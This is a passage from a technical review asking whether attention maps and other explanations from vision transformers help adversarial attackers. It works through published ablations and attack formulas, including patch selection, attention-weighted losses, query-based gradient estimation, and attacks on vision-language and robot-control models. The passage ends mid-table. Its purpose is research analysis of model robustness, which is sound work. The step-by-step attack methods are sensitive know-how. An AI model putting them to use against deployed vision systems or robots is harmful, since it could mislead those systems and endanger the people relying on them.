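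In a real attack, the service may round its scores or return only labels, and the gradient changes as the image does, so the attacker has to estimate it repeatedly. Good query attacks also exploit other regularities in images, which could overlap with the information in the map. The gain of 2.9 is therefore only an illustration, and it depends on the value we chose for $r$.

### Whether attention measures influence

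There is some reason to expect $r$ to be higher than chance. Within one attention head, the class token receives the weighted sum $o = \sum_i A_i v_i$, where $A_i$ is the attention weight of token $i$ and $v_i$ is its value vector. A small change to token $i$ alters its value vector by $\Delta v_i$ and its score before softmax by $\Delta s_i$. If the class token's query stays the same, the sum changes by about

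$$\Delta o \approx A_i\left(\Delta v_i + (v_i - o)\,\Delta s_i\right)$$

Each attention head multiplies a token's contribution to the class token by the token's attention weight, so a token with a weight near zero has almost no direct effect in that head. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that generate text from images. It describes attention weights as controlling one dominant path of the gradient, which helps explain why they can partly predict the effect of removing a region, though it notes that the exact gradient has further terms.

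However, the part in brackets can differ greatly between tokens, and the resulting change may have little effect on the rest of the model. Later layers add another difficulty, because the formula describes how a token in one layer affects the class token, whereas an attacker changes pixels 12 layers earlier.

Language researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights of trained text models with very different ones, and the predictions could stay the same, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts. If two contradictory maps fit the same prediction, it is hard to call either one the reason for it. Serrano and Smith (2019) found only a weak correlation between attention and gradient-based measures. Removing the words with the most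 attention often changed little, while removing words with little attention sometimes changed the prediction drastically.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a model learns to compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in different weights afterwards, one input at a time, doesn't show that the original weights were arbitrary. They also used attention weights to guide a second, simpler model, and weights from ordinary training helped it more than weights trained to be misleading. In their view, whether attention counts as explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) take up this point in *There is More to Attention*, where they distinguish faithfulness (whether a map shows what drives the model's output) from plausibility (whether it agrees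 with human intuition). They also cite Bibal and colleagues (2022), who take the middle position that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

Much of this dispute matters less to an attacker than to someone who wants to understand the model, because an attacker doesn't need the map to be the only possible explanation or to look sensible. Jain and Wallace kept the input fixed and changed the attention weights, while an attacker changes the input and the model then computes new weights, so their result doesn't rule out a high $r$. The weak correlation that Serrano and Smith found is a bigger problem for an attacker, because a map unrelated to the gradient saves no queries.

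One problem specific to ViTs is that tokens exchange information in every layer, so a bright square may be important because of pixels elsewhere. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) demonstrates this with a ViT trained to count objects. The experimenters ran the model on an image with two objects and copied one object's token from a middle layer. They then pasted it over the matching token while the model processed an image that contained only that object. The predicted count rose from one to two. The copied token evidently carried information about the other object too, so an attacker who saw that position highlighted and changed only the pixels there could leave that information intact.

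Raw attention and rollout also ignore the class, so in a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, both animals might be bright. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, apply a class-specific method to such a photograph. For "tusker", an elephant class, it marks the elephant as evidence for the class and the zebra as evidence against it. For "zebra", it reverses the two. An attacker who wants the model to answer "zebra" would like to weaken the elephant region and strengthen the zebra region, but an ordinary attention map doesn't show which region supports which class.

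### Bright patches in empty backgrounds

The brightest squares in an attention map sometimes fall on empty areas, such as plain sky. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2024) traced such artefacts to tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). These tokens appear mainly in background areas with little information, and the model seems to reuse them as storage for its own computations. Darcet and colleagues report that the tokens hold little information about their own patch but a good deal about the whole image. They propose adding a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and can take over this storage role.

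A patch of sky that looks bright on an attention map could mislead an attacker. Its token may matter to the output, but the attacker can change only the patch's pixels, and the token retains little information about them. Changing those pixels would then waste part of the attacker's budget.

The problem varies between models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on several families of ViTs. In the largest version of DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels, the artefact patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in low-information areas, which agrees with what Darcet's team found. But the new study also found large-norm tokens in some small models, whereas Darcet's team had tied them to large ones, and it found none in the original DINO. In another version of DINOv2, some tokens received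 a lot of attention without having a large norm. An attacker who sees a bright patch in the background usually can't tell which of these cases applies.

Explanations of the cause differ too. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that a small set of neurons produces the large norms in several models, and that editing these neurons' activity reduces the artefacts without retraining. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* instead attributes the artefacts to what it calls lazy aggregation, in which the model uses irrelevant background patches as shortcuts for representing the meaning of the whole image. If the second account is right for some models, the background may affect the output more than a person would expect, but knowing this still wouldn't tell an attacker how to change the background.

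### Deletion tests on vision transformers

A deletion test checks a map against the model's behaviour. The tester removes patches in order from most to least important according to the map, and records how the model's accuracy or confidence falls. If the map ranks the influential patches highest, the drop is steep. Many tests also remove the patches in the opposite order, which should have little effect at first.

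Su and Luo tested ViT-Base by blacking out all 196 patches one at a time, once starting with the least important and once with the most important. Their score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second, so a map no better than chance would score about zero. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and their own class-specific method, which also uses gradients, scored 0.38. On photographs from the VOC dataset containing objects of two classes, the scores were 0.15 and 0.46. Attention clearly carried some information about location in both cases, but on the two-class photographs rollout scored only about a third as high as the class-specific method, which fits the concern about maps that ignore the class.

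Ayyar and colleagues included a fake map, as a fair test should. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a score that also compares the two orders of removal. A random map scored 0.02, and a blob in the centre of the picture scored 1.26. A filtered version of rollout, which keeps the heads separate and discards weak attention, scored 8.05 without using any gradients. This is good evidence that attention can locate influential regions better than assuming they are in the middle of the photograph. But the blob was a weak baseline because it came from a 7 by 7 grid with a 1 in the middle and 0s elsewhere, which leaves most of the image unranked. A map that ranked every pixel by its distance from the centre would have been a harder test.

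The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tested rollout on a small ViT that sorts defect patterns on silicon wafers, and scored it by the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Setting the removed pixels to zero, which on these images means background, gave rollout a score of 0.22. Blurring them instead gave 0.69 and dropped rollout from first to third among four combinations of model and explanation method. Blurring may have left enough of a compact defect for the model to recognise. A map that helps an attacker choose which pixels to erase can therefore be a poor guide to which ones to blur.

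On the same wafers, the best available map of influence came from a method called RISE, which scored 0.09. RISE doesn't use attention, only the model's outputs for 4,000 randomly masked copies of the image. This ranking didn't hold everywhere either. On photographs of manufactured goods, rollout overlapped with the real defects better than any of the other models' standard maps, but it was bad at showing what the model relied on, with the worst deletion score among them at 0.77.

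An attention map can badly mislead an attacker about which patches matter to the model. In *CanopyFormer*, Fernando, Ginige and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to mark forest in aerial photographs and also trained its attention to match the correct outline of the forest. The share of the forest that the attention map covered rose from 3% to 75%, and the markings became only slightly less accurate. Removing the quarter of the patches with the most attention lowered the model's total forest score by 12.1%, while removing a random quarter lowered it by 33.0%. An attacker would therefore have done much better erasing random patches than the ones the map highlighted. Most models aren't trained this way, but someone who saw only the map couldn't tell whether a model had been.

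Deletion tests measure $r$ only indirectly, because they remove whole patches, whereas $r$ describes the response to tiny changes. A classifier that assigns a very high probability to "dog" may barely respond to a slight change in the dog's face, even though erasing the face would ruin the prediction. The tests suggest that in ordinary photographs of a single object, the brightest patches probably hold more than their share of the gradient, but they don't show whether that share is 15% or 50%. Anyone with an open ViT could measure it by computing the gradient once per image and calculating what fraction of its summed squares falls inside the brightest patches.

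### What the coloured overlay leaves out

A heat map shows much less than the model computed. In the last layer alone, the class token has 196 patch weights in each of 12 heads, or 2,352 numbers, which the software averages down to 196.

That average can discard useful information about location. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) ranked heads by how strongly they concentrate their attention and made maps from different groups of them. A map scored higher if the model's output recovered quickly as pixels were put back and fell quickly as they were removed. Compared with using all the heads, using only the most concentrated quarter raised the score by an average of 0.26, and using only the least concentrated quarter lowered it by 0.09. In the full method, weighting the heads by concentration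 alone gave a score of 0.33, while combining concentration with gradients gave 0.45. An outsider with an averaged map can't separate the heads again and has no gradients to help choose among them.

When the software then stretches the 196 numbers over a colour scale, one extreme value can hide the differences among the rest. If a background artefact has a weight of 0.30 and no other patch exceeds 0.01, a linear scale with 256 levels puts the other 195 patches in the bottom nine or ten levels. Many of them then look identical, and the attacker cannot tell which 20 of them are the most important.

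Laying the colours over the photograph can also mislead a viewer. In the wafer study, one convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps seemed to follow the different defect patterns, mostly because the wafers showed through. Without the wafers underneath, the maps all showed nearly the same red blob in the upper-left corner.

An attacker who submitted the photograph can undo most of this last step. If the software mixes the heat map and the photograph in equal parts, the attacker can subtract half of the original photograph to recover the heat map's colours, then use a standard colour scale to convert them back into numbers. Rounding makes these numbers slightly inexact, but the attack in our calculation needs only a list of the 20 brightest patches. There are about $2^{90}$ ways to choose 20 patches out of 196, so the list takes about 90 bits, a small part of the 1,568 bits that the map could hold.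 A blurry or low-quality picture of the map may therefore be nearly as useful to this attacker as the exact numbers, as long as the brightest patches still stand out.

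## Experiments in which the attacker also has gradients

Most researchers who build attention into an attack also give the attacker gradients, which makes a published map redundant. Their experiments are still relevant because several include an ablation, which reruns the attack with one part removed or replaced. If only the rule for choosing regions changes, the difference in success measures attention's contribution.

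The gains don't carry over exactly to an attacker without gradients. A gradient already reflects which areas of the image matter, so knowing where attention falls may help these attackers less than it would help one who has only confidence scores. But these attackers also read attention directly from whichever layer works best, which gives them more information than a coloured overlay would.

### Choosing which patch to attack

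The cleanest of these tests is several years old. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, let the attacker rewrite one of a photograph's 196 patches completely and change nothing else. The attacker has to choose a patch, and Patch-Fool picks the one that the model's tokens draw on most. Its score for patch $j$ in layer $l$ is

$$s_j^{(l)} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} A_{ij}^{(l,h)}$$

where $A_{ij}^{(l,h)}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$ of that layer. Take the three-token example again, with the class token's row of (0.114, 0.844, 0.042). Suppose the face's row is (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) and the grass's is (0.05, 0.35, 0.60). The face then scores 0.844 + 0.80 + 0.35 = 1.99 and the grass 0.042 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.74, so the attacker picks the face.

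A raw attention display shows only the class token's row, so it is related to this score but not identical to it. Patch-Fool reads the score once, from layer 5 of 12, before changing anything. In that respect, its attacker resembles someone who looks at a map of the original photograph and then decides which part to change. The attacker then uses gradients to adjust the pixels inside the chosen patch over 250 steps, by any amount.

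To test how much choosing the patch by attention helps, Fu and colleagues attacked 2,500 ImageNet photographs and compared attention with two other rules. One picked a patch at random, and the other picked the patch with the largest average gradient, ignoring signs, a measure known as saliency. The full attack also tries to draw attention towards the patch, but they switched that part off for this comparison. The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, for three sizes of DeiT, a family of ViTs, when the attacker changes one patch.

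| Model | Random patch | Patch chosen by saliency | Patch chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21 | 6.49 | 4.01 |
| DeiT-S | 7.41 | 11.70 | 6.25 |
| DeiT-B | 24.76 | 24.67 | 22.12 |

Without an attack, these models classify between 72% and 82% of photographs correctly. An attacker who chose blindly cut DeiT-S's accuracy from about 80% to 7.41%. Using attention to choose lowered it by a further 1.16 points, or 29 of the 2,500 photographs. On DeiT-B the further drop was 2.64 points, or 66 photographs.

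The gains look larger as a share of the photographs that the model still classified correctly after an attack on a random patch, at about 11% for DeiT-B, 16% for DeiT-S and 23% for DeiT-Ti. But an attacker who can accept a slightly more visible change would gain much more by attacking a second patch than by using attention to choose the first. Two random patches reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 2.22%. Four reduced it to 0.04%, the same as four patches chosen by attention.

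Some of the gain may also be noise. Fu and colleagues give one figure for the random rule, with no range over repeated draws. They also report two figures for attention on DeiT-B under what appears to be the same setting: 22.12% in the main comparison and 21.03% in a test of different layers. They don't explain this difference, which is almost as large as the gain on DeiT-S.

That second test varied the layer from which the attacker reads the score. Among the first six layers, robust accuracy ranged from 21.03% with layer 5 to 23.96% with layer 2. The layer 2 result is less than a point better for the attacker than choosing at random. Scores from later layers generally helped the attacker less than scores from early ones. Fu and colleagues suspect that tokens in later layers contain too much information from other patches to represent their own. Many displayed maps come from the last layer,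 so a map from a typical tool could well help the attacker by less than 2.64 points.

Saliency did worse than chance on the two smaller models. It measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the original photograph, but this attacker makes enormous changes, and a patch that is sensitive to tiny changes isn't necessarily the best one to overwrite. On ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, choosing patches by saliency lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.57% to 24.00% and ResNet-152's from 32.09% to 22.64%. Knowing where to attack evidently helped far more on those networks than on ViTs.

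### Why position matters so little on a ViT

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, help explain the difference. They trained DeiTs and ResNets with the same settings, attacked one grid square at a time, and recorded the attack success rate at each position. Patches near the centre of the picture worked best on the ResNets, while every position worked about equally well on the DeiTs.

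Photographers tend to centre their subject, so the ResNet pattern could have come from the photographs, not the network. Gu and colleagues therefore collected one set of images with the main object in a corner and another with it exactly in the middle. The ResNet was still weakest at the centre when the objects were in the corners, and the DeiT was still about equally weak everywhere when they were in the middle. Knowing where the object is, which is most of what a good attention map shows, therefore hardly helped with placing the patch for a ViT.

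These are averages over many photographs. Each photograph could still have its own weak spot, unrelated to the object, that doesn't show up in the average. The small gains in the Patch-Fool test allow for that possibility.

Gu and colleagues suggest that position matters little because each patch in a ViT interacts with every other patch on equal terms. Attention also depends on the pixels, which the attacker controls. In the three-token example, the class token's query is (1, 2, 0, 1) and the grass's key is (0, 0, 3, 0), so the grass gets 4% of the weight. Suppose the attacker repaints the grass so that its key becomes (2, 4, 0, 2). Its score rises from 0 to 12, or 6 after the division by two, and softmax gives the grass 95% of the weight and the face 5%. An attacker who can do this doesn't need to start from a patch that is bright on the attention map. Gu and colleagues made rollout maps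 after attacking real models, and these maps show attention moving to the altered patch.

A finished patch pattern still fooled DeiT-tiny in up to 29% of cases after being moved by exactly one grid square. Moving it by a single pixel cut that to under 3%, because the pattern no longer lined up with the model's patches. Alignment also matters when placing a new pattern. Success on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9% when the attacker put the patch at a random spot that ignored the grid. This 13.6-point drop is about five times the largest gain from attention in the Patch-Fool test, and an attacker can usually learn the grid from the published architecture.

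When the changes to the image are faint, the size of the attacked area matters most. With changes limited to 8/255, attacking a single grid square fooled DeiT-small only 4.1% of the time. Attacking a block of four squares raised this to 38.7%, and attacking a quarter of the image raised it to 100%. An attacker who used an attention map to pick one bright square, and attacked only that square, would lose nearly all of the attack's strength.

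### Choosing which tokens count

Some attacks use attention less directly. The attacker may change every pixel in the image, but uses attention to give some tokens more weight than others when measuring the attack's progress. The useful changes can fall outside the heavily weighted tokens because tokens exchange information in every layer. For example, the best way to disturb the token for a dog's face may include changing the grass.

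PA-Attack, which Mei and colleagues aimed at models that answer questions about images, works like this. Its attacker tries to push each token's final vector away from its original direction. Leaving out the other parts of the attack, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_j w_j\left(1 - \cos(v_j, v'_j)\right), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{a_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{a_k/T}}$$

where $v_j$ and $v'_j$ are the vectors for token $j$ before and after the change, $a_j$ is the class token's attention to it in a middle layer, and $T$ is 1/20. A patch with 5% of the attention counts $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as much as a patch with none. The vision encoder cuts the image into 256 patches, so an average patch has about 0.4% of the attention and counts only 1.08 times as much. The weighting therefore favours a few very bright patches and treats the rest almost equally. Mei and colleagues tried sharper weights, and the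 attack got worse.

They measured the percentage by which the attack lowered the model's score on each task. In the ablation they attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that pairs a CLIP encoder with a language model, using a budget of 4/255 and 100 steps. Adding attention weights, and nothing else, had mixed effects:

| Task | Equal weights | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (describing photographs) | 93.8 | 93.7 |
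| Flickr30k (describing photographs) | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 72.8 | 72.3 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 48.4 | 50.9 |

The average gain is 0.65 points. Running the unweighted attack for another 50 steps gained 2.1 points on average, about three times as much.

Attention did identify tokens that the model relied on. When Mei and colleagues masked some of the tokens, the model did better if they kept the tokens with the most attention than if they kept random ones. Yet the attack gained little from the attention map. A likely reason is that the gradient already gave the attacker most of the same information.

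The attack worked better when Mei and colleagues recalculated the weights partway through. The attacker takes 50 steps, runs the partly altered image through the encoder to get new weights, and takes another 100 steps with them. On TextVQA, this reduced the score by 86.3%, compared with 81.1% for an attack of the same length that kept its first weights. The gains on the other three tasks were between 0.2 and 2.0 points. Both versions also steered the image towards a very different set of features.

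A static published map can't supply this second gain, because the new weights come from the partly altered image. Mei and colleagues found that attention gradually moves towards things like background elements during the attack, so the old map becomes misleading just as a new one would start to help. A service that drew a new map for every image it received could provide the update with one more query, but the attacker would still need the encoder's gradients to use it.

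*GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Patch-Fool's) compares attention with random choice more directly. It attacks models that describe aerial and satellite images, trying to make them describe, say, a residential area as a parking lot. The attacker has no access to the target model and computes all gradients and attention on five public CLIP encoders, in the hope that the altered image will also fool the target. In each encoder, the attacker selects half of the altered image's tokens and tries to make them resemble tokens from a picture of the desired scene. As in PA-Attack, the selection determines only which tokens the attack tries to match, and every pixel may change.

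The ablation tried four ways of selecting the tokens on 500 pairs of images. An attack succeeded if the target model's description of the altered image was close enough in meaning to its description of the desired scene. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Target model | Random | Attention (rollout) | Gradient | Attention and gradient combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.6 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 73.2 |
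| TeoChat | 67.2 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4 | 45.6 | 49.6 | 50.0 |

Attention beats random choice by three image pairs on LLaVA, six on TeoChat and one on GPT-5-mini. Differences this small could easily be chance, and *GeoThreat* describes attention alone as bringing no evident gain. Its explanation is that attention mostly reflects what matters for recognising the image as it is, while the attacker needs to know which tokens will move most easily towards the desired scene. Ordinary attention maps had the same weakness with the photograph of the elephant and the zebra.

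The combined rule did better, especially on LLaVA, where it beat random choice by 6.6 points. It multiplies each attention weight by a gradient that measures how changing the weight would affect similarity to the desired scene, then drops negative products. An attention map could supply only the attention weights. On GPT-5-mini, the gradient alone came within 0.4 points of the combined rule.

### Attention weights on a robot's camera

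The largest gain from attention in these experiments comes from ADVLA, the attack on the robot-control model OpenVLA. Zhang and colleagues tested it in a simulator, with 500 trials in each of four groups of tasks, and altered the camera image at every time step. They measured the share of tasks the robot failed, which was 23.5% without any attack.

With a budget of 2/255, the plain attack raised the average failure rate to 39.15%. Weighting the gradient by attention raised it to 47.35%, a gain of 8.2 points, and the gains in individual groups ranged from 6 to 9.2 points. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference of that size over 2,000 trials. At 4/255 the gain shrank to 1.7 points, from 90.70% to 92.40%, and at 8/255 both versions made the robot fail every time.

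The attacks with the smaller budgets also took very few steps, two at 2/255 and four at 4/255. Adding a fifth step, which takes about 0.06 seconds, to the plain attack at 4/255 raised the failure rate it caused from 90.70% to 99.75%, a much larger gain than attention gave.

The reported tables contain no comparison with random or shuffled weights, which would show whether the attacker needed the real map. The "random noise" row shows what happens when someone adds noise to the image without using gradients, so it is evidence about the value of gradients, not attention. The attention maps that Zhang and colleagues display focus mainly on the robot's arm, which a person could find in the camera image unaided, so a hand-drawn mask over the arm would have been another good control.

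There is also a puzzle in the method. As the paper prints it, each step is

$$I_{t+1} = I_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(G_t \odot \tilde{A}\right)$$

where $G_t$ is the gradient and $\tilde{A}$ is the attention map, enlarged to the size of the image. Attention weights are positive, and multiplying a number by a positive weight doesn't change its sign. A gradient of −0.3 with a weight of 0.02 becomes −0.006, and the pixel value still moves down by the full $\alpha$. The weighted attack should then take the same steps as the plain one. (The method of enlargement can produce a few slightly negative values, but those would push pixels in the wrong direction.) The gain must come from something the formula leaves out, perhaps in the code or in how the runs differed. Until someone clears this up, the 8.2 points are weak evidence that attention helped.

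Zhang and colleagues also tried limiting the changes to the patches with the most attention, less than 10% of the image. This barely affected the failure rate, which was 39.10% at 2/255 and 91.38% at 4/255. If the result is right, attention made the attack harder to see but no more successful, which could still be a real advantage for an attacker. The result is surprising because a faint attack on DeiT-small lost so much strength when Gu and colleagues confined it to a few patches. This experiment also lacked a control, so a random tenth of the patches might have worked just as well.

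### Attacks that change the attention itself

An attacker with gradients can also try to disrupt the model's attention. Several of the strongest attacks do this, but none of them uses a published attention map, so they don't show that publishing the maps is dangerous.

Patch-Fool in its full form is a mild example. Besides raising the classification loss, it rewards changes that make other tokens pay more attention to the altered patch. Adding this second aim lowered DeiT-B's robust accuracy from 22.12% to 18.95%, a slightly larger gain than the attacker got from choosing the patch by attention. The two aims can conflict. When Fu and colleagues simply added the two objectives, robust accuracy rose to 63.46%, and the attack improved only after they corrected for the conflict.

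*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) found a reason why ordinary gradient attacks such as PGD leave attention weights largely unchanged. A pixel can affect an attention head's output through the value vectors or through the weights. In the models the paper examined, the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller, because softmax has a small gradient when one score dominates. These attacks therefore work mainly through the values.

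Their attack, Attention-Fool, avoids the problem by working with the scores before softmax. In each head it computes

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \frac{q_j \cdot k_{*}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $q_j$ is the query of token $j$ and $k_{*}$ is the key of the token under the attacker's control. Raising $L$ makes that token more attractive to all the others at once. The attack combines the results over all heads and layers in a way that favours the heads where it is doing best, and adds the usual classification loss. A second version considers only the class token's query.

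Lovisotto and colleagues put the altered patch in the top left corner of every photograph, where there is usually nothing of interest. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an ordinary PGD attack lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 13.5%, and the class-token version of Attention-Fool lowered it to 2.6%. With momentum, a standard refinement that carries part of each step into the next, accuracy fell to 3.1% under the ordinary attack and 0.1% under Attention-Fool. Attention-Fool's advantage was proportionally smaller on DeiT-B, where accuracy with momentum was 16.8% under the ordinary attack and 13.1% under Attention-Fool.

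These results don't involve choosing a location for the patch. Lovisotto and colleagues call that choice "orthogonal" to their method, meaning an attacker could combine the two. Their comparisons also give an idea of how much gradients help. A random-search patch attack, which uses no gradients, left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy, while ordinary PGD, which uses them, left it with 13.5%. By comparison, the map in the Patch-Fool test made a difference of at most 2.64 points.

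*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to detection transformers, which find and label objects in a scene. The attack makes faint changes to the whole image, using a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. Detectors are scored by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when they find more of the objects, label them correctly and draw accurate boxes around them. On the 5,000 images of the COCO validation set, the attack cut the mAP of the detector DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 0.97. The strongest earlier attack with the same budget and number of steps left the mAP about four times as high.

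This attacker uses the clean image's attention scores only to set a target for the damage. One version reverses their order, so that the token with the highest score gets the lowest. Another shuffles them, and a third moves the peak to the token that had received the least attention. The fourth sets every score to zero, which spreads attention evenly and requires no knowledge of the original pattern. All four reduced DETR-R50 to below 3 mAP. The attacker also chooses which tokens to attack without an attention map, by taking those inside the boxes that the detector drew on the clean image. Anyone who uses a detector can normally see its boxes, but an outsider lacks the gradient of the attention scores with respect to the pixels.

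AFOG, an earlier attack on detection transformers that Jayasundara and colleagues describe, concentrates its changes in certain regions of the image. While optimising the perturbation, it learns a map of where to change the image more. This map comes from the detector's response to the attack, not from its attention to the clean image. AFOG also disrupts the detector's attention, as a side effect of attacking the detections.

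### The gain from attention alone

The table below collects the ablations that changed only the use of attention. A positive gain means a stronger attack. For robust accuracy, the gain is the number of points by which accuracy fell. For ADVLA, "without attention" means the plain attack on the whole image. The measures differ too much to average meaningfully. None of the comparisons includes a plausible fake map, such as a blob in the middle of the image, so even the small gains may not come from the real attention pattern.

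| Attack and target | Use of attention | Measure (%) | Without attention | With attention | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-Fool on DeiT-Ti (Fu and colleagues) | Choosing one patch, against random choice | Robust accuracy | 5.21 | 4.01 | 1.20 |
| Patch-Fool on DeiT-S | Same | Robust accuracy | 7.41 | 6.25 | 1.16 |
| Patch-Fool on DeiT-B | Same | Robust accuracy | 24.76 | 22.12 | 2.64 |
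| PA-Attack on LLaVA, COCO (Mei and colleagues) | Weighting tokens in the loss, against equal weights | Score reduction | 93.8 | 93.7 | −0.1 |
| PA-Attack, Flickr30k | Same | Score reduction | 91.9 | 92.6 | 0.7 |
| PA-Attack, TextVQA | Same | Score reduction | 72.8 | 72.3 | −0.5 |
| PA-Attack, VQAv2 | Same | Score reduction | 48.4 | 50.9 | 2.5 |
| ADVLA on OpenVLA, budget 2/255 (Zhang and colleagues) | Weighting the gradient | Failure rate | 39.15 | 47.35 | 8.20 |
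| ADVLA, 4/255 | Weighting the gradient | Failure rate | 90.70 | 92.40 | 1.70 |
| ADVLA, 2/255 | Changing only the top patches | Failure rate | 39.15 | 39.10 | −0.05 |
| ADVLA, 4/255 | Changing only the top patches | Failure rate | 90.70 | 91.38 | 0.68 |
| ADVLA, 2/255 | Counting only the top tokens in the loss | Failure rate | 39.15 | 38.15 | −1.00 |
| ADVLA, 4/255 | Counting only the top tokens in the loss | Failure rate | 90.70 | 87.53 | −3.17 |
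| GeoThreat on LLaVA (Fu and colleagues) | Selecting tokens for the loss, against random choice | Attack success | 66.6 | 67.2 | 0.6 |
| GeoThreat on TeoChat | Same | Attack success | 67.2 | 68.4 | 1.2 |
| GeoThreat on GPT-5-mini | Same | Attack success | 45.4 | 45.6 | 0.2 |

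## Experiments in which the attacker has only outputs and an explanation

A published map is most likely to help an attacker who would otherwise see only the model's outputs. In the most thorough test of this setting, Quan and colleagues (2022) attacked a ResNet-50 using 100 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly.

They ran their attacks in two versions. In the first, the service returns confidence scores and the attacker accepts any wrong class. In the second, it returns only a label and the attacker wants one particular wrong class. As in the Boundary Attack, this second attacker starts from a photograph of that class and moves it towards the original. They limit the size of the whole change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, to 1.25 with scores and 12.5 with labels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change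 evenly, 1.25 moves each value by less than one level out of 255, and 12.5 by about eight.

Three of the six explanations they tried are the raw gradient, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over several noisy copies of the image) and integrated gradients (the average gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, multiplied by the difference between the two). All three stay close to the gradient and give a signed number for every pixel value. Guided backpropagation resembles the gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. The sixth, Grad-CAM, is the closest to an attention map.

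### Three uses for an explanation

An attacker who has scores but no explanation can estimate the gradient by sampling. For each random direction $u_b$, the attacker sends two images, one moved slightly along $u_b$ and one moved the opposite way, and compares the scores $f$:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{2\delta B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(f(x+\delta u_b)-f(x-\delta u_b)\right)u_b$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the move and $B$ is the number of directions. The attacker takes a step based on this estimate, as in PGD, and repeats the process. If the attacker sees only labels, each direction counts as +1 if the moved image falls in the target class and −1 otherwise.

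Quan and colleagues improve on this in three ways. The attacker can treat the explanation as a guess at the gradient and mix it into every direction:

$$u_b = \sqrt{\lambda}\,u + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,e$$

where $u$ is random, $e$ is the explanation scaled to length one, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the direction is random. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.9$.

Many displays omit the signs, which makes the explanation useless as a guess. The attacker can still use it to guide where to sample, by replacing $e$ in the formula with $|e| \odot u$. The signs of the changes stay random, but the changes are larger where the map is bright.

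The third option is to use the explanation as training data. The attacker fine-tunes a surrogate model until it gives the target's label for the image and its explanation is as close as possible to the target's. The surrogate's gradient then guides the sampling. The attacker has to know which explanation method the service uses. This option doesn't work with LIME, because the attacker can't differentiate LIME's output with respect to the surrogate's parameters.

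### Why a poor guess misleads

An estimate made by sampling can be wrong in two ways. It scatters from one set of random directions to the next, which is its variance, and more queries reduce that. Its average may also differ from the true gradient, which is its bias, and more queries don't help with that at all. If $g$ is the true gradient, $n$ the number of pixel values and $\theta$ the angle between $g$ and $e$, Quan and colleagues give

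$$\text{bias} = (1-\lambda)^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\lambda^2(n+1)\lVert g\rVert^2 + 4\lambda(1-\lambda)(g\cdot e)^2\right)$$

As $\lambda$ falls, the attacker relies more on the explanation and less on chance, so the variance shrinks and reaches zero at $\lambda = 0$. But the bias grows unless the explanation points along the gradient.

If an image has two pixel values and the gradient is (3, −4), a signed explanation of (0.6, −0.8) points exactly along the gradient, so there is no bias. Removing the signs changes the explanation to (0.6, 0.8). An attacker who relies on it entirely then estimates the gradient as (−0.84, −1.12). The attacker has learned from the queries to move against the map, which is right for the second value and wrong for the first. A small step in this direction raises the loss by only 28% as much as an equally long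 step along the true gradient, however many queries the attacker makes.

The problem is much worse with 150,528 values. If positive and negative derivatives are about equally common, their effects mostly cancel, as in our earlier calculation for a single patch. Grad-CAM and attention maps have no negative values, so they don't show which derivatives are positive and which are negative.

By our calculation, the published variance leaves out several terms, the largest being about $\lambda(1-\lambda)n(g\cdot e)^2/B$. With these terms included, the variance still falls as $\lambda$ falls, so the argument holds. The derivation also gives each entry of $u$ a variance of one, which makes $u$ about 388 times as long as $e$. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the explanation would then reduce the variance by at most 19%, far too little to explain the savings the experiments found. The random part was presumably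 much shorter in practice.

### Results by type of explanation

The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for the version with scores.

| Explanation | Use | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
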